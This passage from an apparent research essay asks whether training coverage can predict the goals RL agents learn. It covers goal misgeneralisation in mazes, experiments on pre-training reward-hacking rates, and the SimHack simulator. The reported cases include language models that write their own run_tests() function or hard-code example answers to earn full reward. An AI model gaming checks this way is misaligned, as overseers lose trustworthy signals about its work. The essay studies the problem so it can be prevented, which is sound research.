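Designers have to guess what matters before they can measure the share of states visited, even though the measure is attractive because it seems to require no thought about goals. Including the position of the cheese in the state is one such guess. A designer who tries to avoid guessing by including everything visible soon has too many states to cover. If the maze also has 50 possible wallpapers, the 10,000 pairs become 500,000 combinations, and even a thorough run visits a tiny share of them.

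Entropy has the same problem, and in large environments it also has to be estimated. Zisselman and colleagues' estimate compares only screens from the same episode, so it can't detect that the cheese moves between episodes. A pixel-based comparison of screens from different episodes would help only a little, because moving the cheese changes few pixels.

The two measures can also rank real runs differently. Amortila and colleagues compared exploration methods in MountainCar, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to get out of a valley. Their L1-Coverage method reached about twice as many distinct states as a method that maximizes entropy, even though the second method achieved higher entropy. They conclude that entropy may not be the best stand-in for exploration.

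### The return that a proxy loses

The most direct measure is the average return that a policy loses in training by pursuing the proxy, because training responds to differences in return. A designer could estimate this loss by training a second agent on the proxy reward, running it in the training levels and scoring it with the intended reward. This measure can reveal a problem that the others miss. In Shah and colleagues' shield example, the data distinguished the goals, but pursuing the wrong one lost little reward.

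Existing experiments show that this measure isn't enough by itself to predict the learned goal. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse lost the same return in a distinguishing maze whether it stayed in the corner or took the dish. Yet ordinary training needed about ten times as many of these mazes to prevent the corner goal as to prevent the dish goal. Making the dish more prominent also made the dish goal more likely, although the return lost by pursuing it stayed the same.

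A good predictor would therefore need to include how easily the network learns each goal. Brown and Young's latent policy gradients do something like this for colours and shapes, but they first have to be fitted to many trained agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different preferences even though they differed only in their random seeds, so coverage measurements could at best give the probability of each goal.

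### How common the behaviour is before training

An untrained mouse moves roughly at random, so its rate of corner-seeking gives little information. The starting rate is more useful for language models, which may occasionally show the unwanted behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden extra reward if the story contained a certain word. The company, which sells computing for AI training, used a different word in each run:

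| Word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The starting rate ranked the words almost perfectly. But no word was rare enough to be safe, since "Tuesday" was in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100 and still becoming more common. The rates of the three rarest words correspond to only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so their order could be due to chance.

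Finding no examples of a behaviour before training is therefore only mildly reassuring. If none appear in 1,024 samples, the behaviour's true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). "Copper" was about that common and took only 45 steps.

The starting rate is less useful for comparing different tasks. In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word, "silver", the same but changed how it scored the visible writing task. When a response had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half the responses by step 38. When the visible reward was the average of seven checks, the model could improve steadily, and the word took 77 steps to reach the same level. Prime Intellect's explanation is that a hack spreads faster when the model has little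 to gain from doing the task properly.

### SimHack: forecasting when a known exploit takes over

*SimHack* comes closest to testing whether researchers can predict behaviour before training. It forecasts when reward hacking will take over in a planned run. Its dataset contains 325 runs under 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt. The runs produced more than 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

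Two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, solved programming problems from LeetCode. In 305 of the runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own run_tests() and earn full reward if its solution passed. In the other 20 runs, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

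The simulator doesn't model the network. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else, and it starts from responses sampled before training. Each simulated step has two parts:

1. The simulator takes the prompts that come next in the recipe and randomly draws the outcomes of their responses.
2. It updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those it didn't use in this step.

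In simplified form, the update is

S′ ∝ m(B) × S + b(B)

where S is the current set of probabilities, S′ is the next one and B is the batch of outcomes. The multiplier m strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and b adds to them. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. (The program applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the results valid as probabilities.) The researchers fit m and b to the step-by-step records of real runs.

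In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all under one recipe. They then used it to forecast the onset for the larger model under eight other combinations of model and settings, with 100 simulations of each, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. For comparison, they also used five of the real runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

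| Forecast from | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator could beat real runs because onset varies from run to run, which makes the median of only five runs unreliable. More real runs would probably have narrowed the gap. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never took over in its runs. The researchers set the onset to the last step in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the real runs.

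The simulator had little advantage in predicting early takeovers, which a cautious designer would care most about. The researchers also forecast the step by which hacking would have taken over in a fifth of runs, and scored the forecasts with an error measure that penalizes late forecasts more heavily than early ones. The average error was 0.079 for the simulator and 0.083 for five real runs. The simulator did better on four recipes and worse on three.

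### What changes the onset

The initial hacking rate didn't determine when hacking became dominant. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that hacked less, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's results, because its word experiment kept the task fixed and changed only the word.

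The kind of hack also matters. In the runs where a model could hard-code the examples, many early responses were ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass them. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated, so a designer who tracked only the most common early failure would have missed it. The fitted b can help identify the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread, and the three highest-ranked problems all had responses with hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts.

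Sampling more responses per prompt, up to 64 instead of the usual 16, tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But the study measures onset in training steps, and a step with 64 responses per prompt contains four times as many responses as a step with 16. An earlier onset therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer responses to learn the hack.

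The order of the prompts had a large effect. Hacking took over earlier when the easiest problems came first than under many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. They also designed new orders by hand and used the simulator to choose four of them. In real runs with these four, the takeover came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of correct solutions before it was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. The researchers did not compare the chosen orders with the designs they had rejected, so it is unclear how much the simulator contributed beyond the hand design.

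The different orders used the same set of problems, so a coverage measure that only records which problems occurred in training would give every order the same score, even though the onset differed greatly. A predictor may therefore need to include when the agent meets each situation, as well as how often.

A simulation takes little compute once the simulator exists. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computation when a designer compares three or more recipes.

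### Why this isn't yet a forecast of goals

*SimHack* forecasts when a known behaviour will take over, and it needs a program that can detect that behaviour during training. It doesn't predict which unknown goal a model will learn. In run A, the mouse reaches the cheese in every successful episode, whether it has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. A simulator with the categories "correct", "hacking" and "other" would count all these episodes as correct and forecast only rising success. To forecast corner-seeking, it would need training levels where the cheese is not in the corner, and a separate category for going to the corner in those levels.

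The forecasts may also fail for other models. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI had more trouble than expected producing hacking with reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In its fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. SimHack learns how hacking spreads between problems from its reference runs, which all used Qwen3. Its fitted values may therefore be wrong for GPT-OSS, although researchers could refit the simulator.

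### What watching an agent can't settle

Designers could also try to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from what it did in training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives how much an observer can predict with certainty. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results. The observer also assumes that the agent has learned the correct probabilities of those results and picks the action it expects to be best. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

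The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then gives every patient a drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. The observer can't be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1, even though that choice may seem obvious.

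The data don't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. If treatment 1 failed for all of them, it would work for 40 per cent of patients overall. If treatment 0 worked for all of them, it would work for 20 + 60 = 80 per cent. Everything the AI did in training is compatible with both its belief that treatment 1 is better and the opposite belief.

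When the observer has no other information about the patient, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 reduces to

p × r₁ > p × r₀ + (1 − p)

where p is the share of the training data in which the situation occurs, and r₁ and r₀ are the success rates of the two treatments there. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8. The situation would have to make up more than two thirds of the data before the observer could rule out treatment 0. Even if treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did, it would have to make up more than half.

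This is a much stricter requirement than the 1 to 10 per cent of distinguishing levels that was enough in some maze experiments. The theorem allows for any hidden connection between a patient's blood pressure and their response to treatment. A maze generator that moves the cheese at random rules out such a connection, so a designer who knows this can predict more from the same data. The paper shows that such knowledge narrows the range of possible behaviour, and so does data from several environments that someone has deliberately changed. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

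Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the AI optimizes its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that a patient who is healthy by the official measure is also healthy by the AI's measure at least 90 per cent of the time. The paper expresses the AI's preference for treatment 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the lowest value the observer can't rule out falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

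These are limits on what an observer can prove. A forecast can still be right most of the time if real networks tend to learn some of the possible goals and not others, but making one requires evidence about those tendencies. If training is fully ambiguous between two goals, as in Friedl and colleagues' lemma, agents with different goals could leave identical records, and no measure calculated from those records could distinguish them.

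### Counting without naming the proxy

The main objection to counting distinguishing situations is that someone must first name the proxy. If designers can name it, they can often add levels that penalize it, but the proxies that cause trouble after deployment may be ones nobody thought of. Naming the wrong proxy can also give false confidence, since levels that rule out "go to the exact corner" may not rule out "search the upper right region".

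Designers can avoid naming the proxy by searching for levels where the agent has high regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do. But regret depends on the current policy, so designers can't calculate it from the training plan alone. The ratio κ compares how common each level is in deployment and in training. Designers can calculate it without naming a proxy, but they need to know how common each level is in deployment.

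A more systematic approach is to consider many possible goals at once and measure how many the data exclude. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of this for an observer who wants to infer an agent's reward function. If an agent takes the shortest path to square x and passes square y on the way, it might value only x or both squares. The observer can learn more by moving the walls. If the agent then goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, the observer knows that y has value too.

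Observing an agent in an environment rules out the reward functions that don't fit its behaviour there. Amin and Singh's algorithm estimates how many reward functions each new environment would exclude in the worst case, and picks the environment that would exclude the most. They prove that it needs only moderately more environments than the best possible plan. If the best plan uses n environments, the algorithm gets within ε of the same reduction in the volume of possible reward functions using at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume and ε is a chosen margin of error.

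The method was tested in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best estimate was still off by more than 5 on average for at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes worked much better. Some ambiguity always remains, because an agent that values every square equally could behave in any way.

A designer could adapt this idea to measure coverage before training. The designer would list a large family of possible goals, find a good policy for each, and score each policy with the intended reward in the training levels. The measure would be the share of goals whose policies come within ε of the best training return but do badly in other levels. If ε were 0.02, the policy for "reach the corner" would score within ε of the best return in run A but not in run B. The designer wouldn't need to suspect the corner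 in particular, as long as the family included it.

The difficulty is then choosing the family of reward functions. Amin and Singh's reward functions give a value to each square, so they can represent "reach the corner" but not "reach the cheese wherever it is". A family that gives a value to each of the 10,000 pairs of mouse and cheese positions would include both goals, but also a vast number of strange ones, such as reaching the cheese unless it is in cell 37. Run B's data might not be enough to rule out many of these. If the measure treated all of them as equally likely, it would again be close to counting joint positions. To do better, the designer has to judge which goals a network is likely to learn, which requires assumptions about inductive bias.

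A simpler starting point is Shah and colleagues' proposal to vary the features that never change in training. The designer has to think of the right features but doesn't need to guess the goal. Features that change together also need to be varied separately, because colour and shape can both vary and still always identify the same object. This wouldn't catch every proxy, but a feature such as the position of the cheese is easier to notice than the goal an agent might learn from it.

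### A test that would decide the matter

Researchers could test this directly by training many agents, measuring their coverage and checking which measures predict their goals in unfamiliar environments. They could use about eight environments, including the corner, dish and key mazes, CoinRun and mazes with coloured shapes. Before training, they would publish the intended goal, the proxy and the test levels for each environment, so that they couldn't choose a proxy afterwards to match the agents' behaviour.

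In each environment, researchers would vary the share of distinguishing levels separately from how widely the agent explores. Some runs would then resemble run A, with wide exploration and no moved cheese, and others would resemble run B. This separation is essential because if exploration and distinguishing levels always increased together, the share of cells visited could appear to predict the goal only because it rose with the real cause.

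Each recipe would need about twenty agents. If 10 per cent of a recipe's agents learn the proxy, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five agents will show it, but only a 12 per cent chance that none of twenty will.

One team would calculate the measures that depend on the proxy. Another team, which hadn't seen the list of proxies, would calculate the share of states visited, the entropy and what share of a broad family of goals the data rule out. Both would record how often agents reached the intended goal in training levels that distinguish it from the proxy. The final tests would count how often each agent reached the intended goal, the proxy or neither, so that an agent that got lost wouldn't be counted as having the wrong goal.

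The researchers would use five environments to fit a formula that turns each measure into a probability, then predict the results in the other three. Holding out whole environments matters because a formula that fits the dish mazes could fail badly in the corner mazes.

The predictions would have to beat simple baselines. One would predict the average rate of proxy-seeking from the first five environments for every agent, and another would use only the return in training. A third would use the results of five real agents trained with the same recipe, as in *SimHack*. If the researchers added either of the two language-model-like cases, where the starting behaviour is known, a fourth baseline would use the initial rate of that behaviour.

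A suitable score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent learned the proxy and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 30 of 100 agents learn the proxy. Predicting 30 per cent for all of them scores 0.21. Now suppose a measure picks out 30 agents as high-risk, of which 24 learn the proxy, and 6 of the other 70 also do. Predicting 80 per cent for the first group and 8.6 per cent for the second scores 0.10, so the measure has roughly halved the error. The researchers should also check calibration, meaning that about 80 per cent of the agents with a predicted risk of 80 per cent really do learn the proxy. (These figures are invented.)

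If the lost return predicted goals well in the held-out environments, designers could use it to check a training plan for any proxy they can name. If it worked only after the researchers added a measure of how easily the network learns each goal, designers would need to estimate that ease for each new kind of network and input. Success by the team that didn't know the proxies would be the most valuable result, because it would answer the main objection. If no measure predicted goals better than training five agents and testing them, designers would gain more from building more varied tests.
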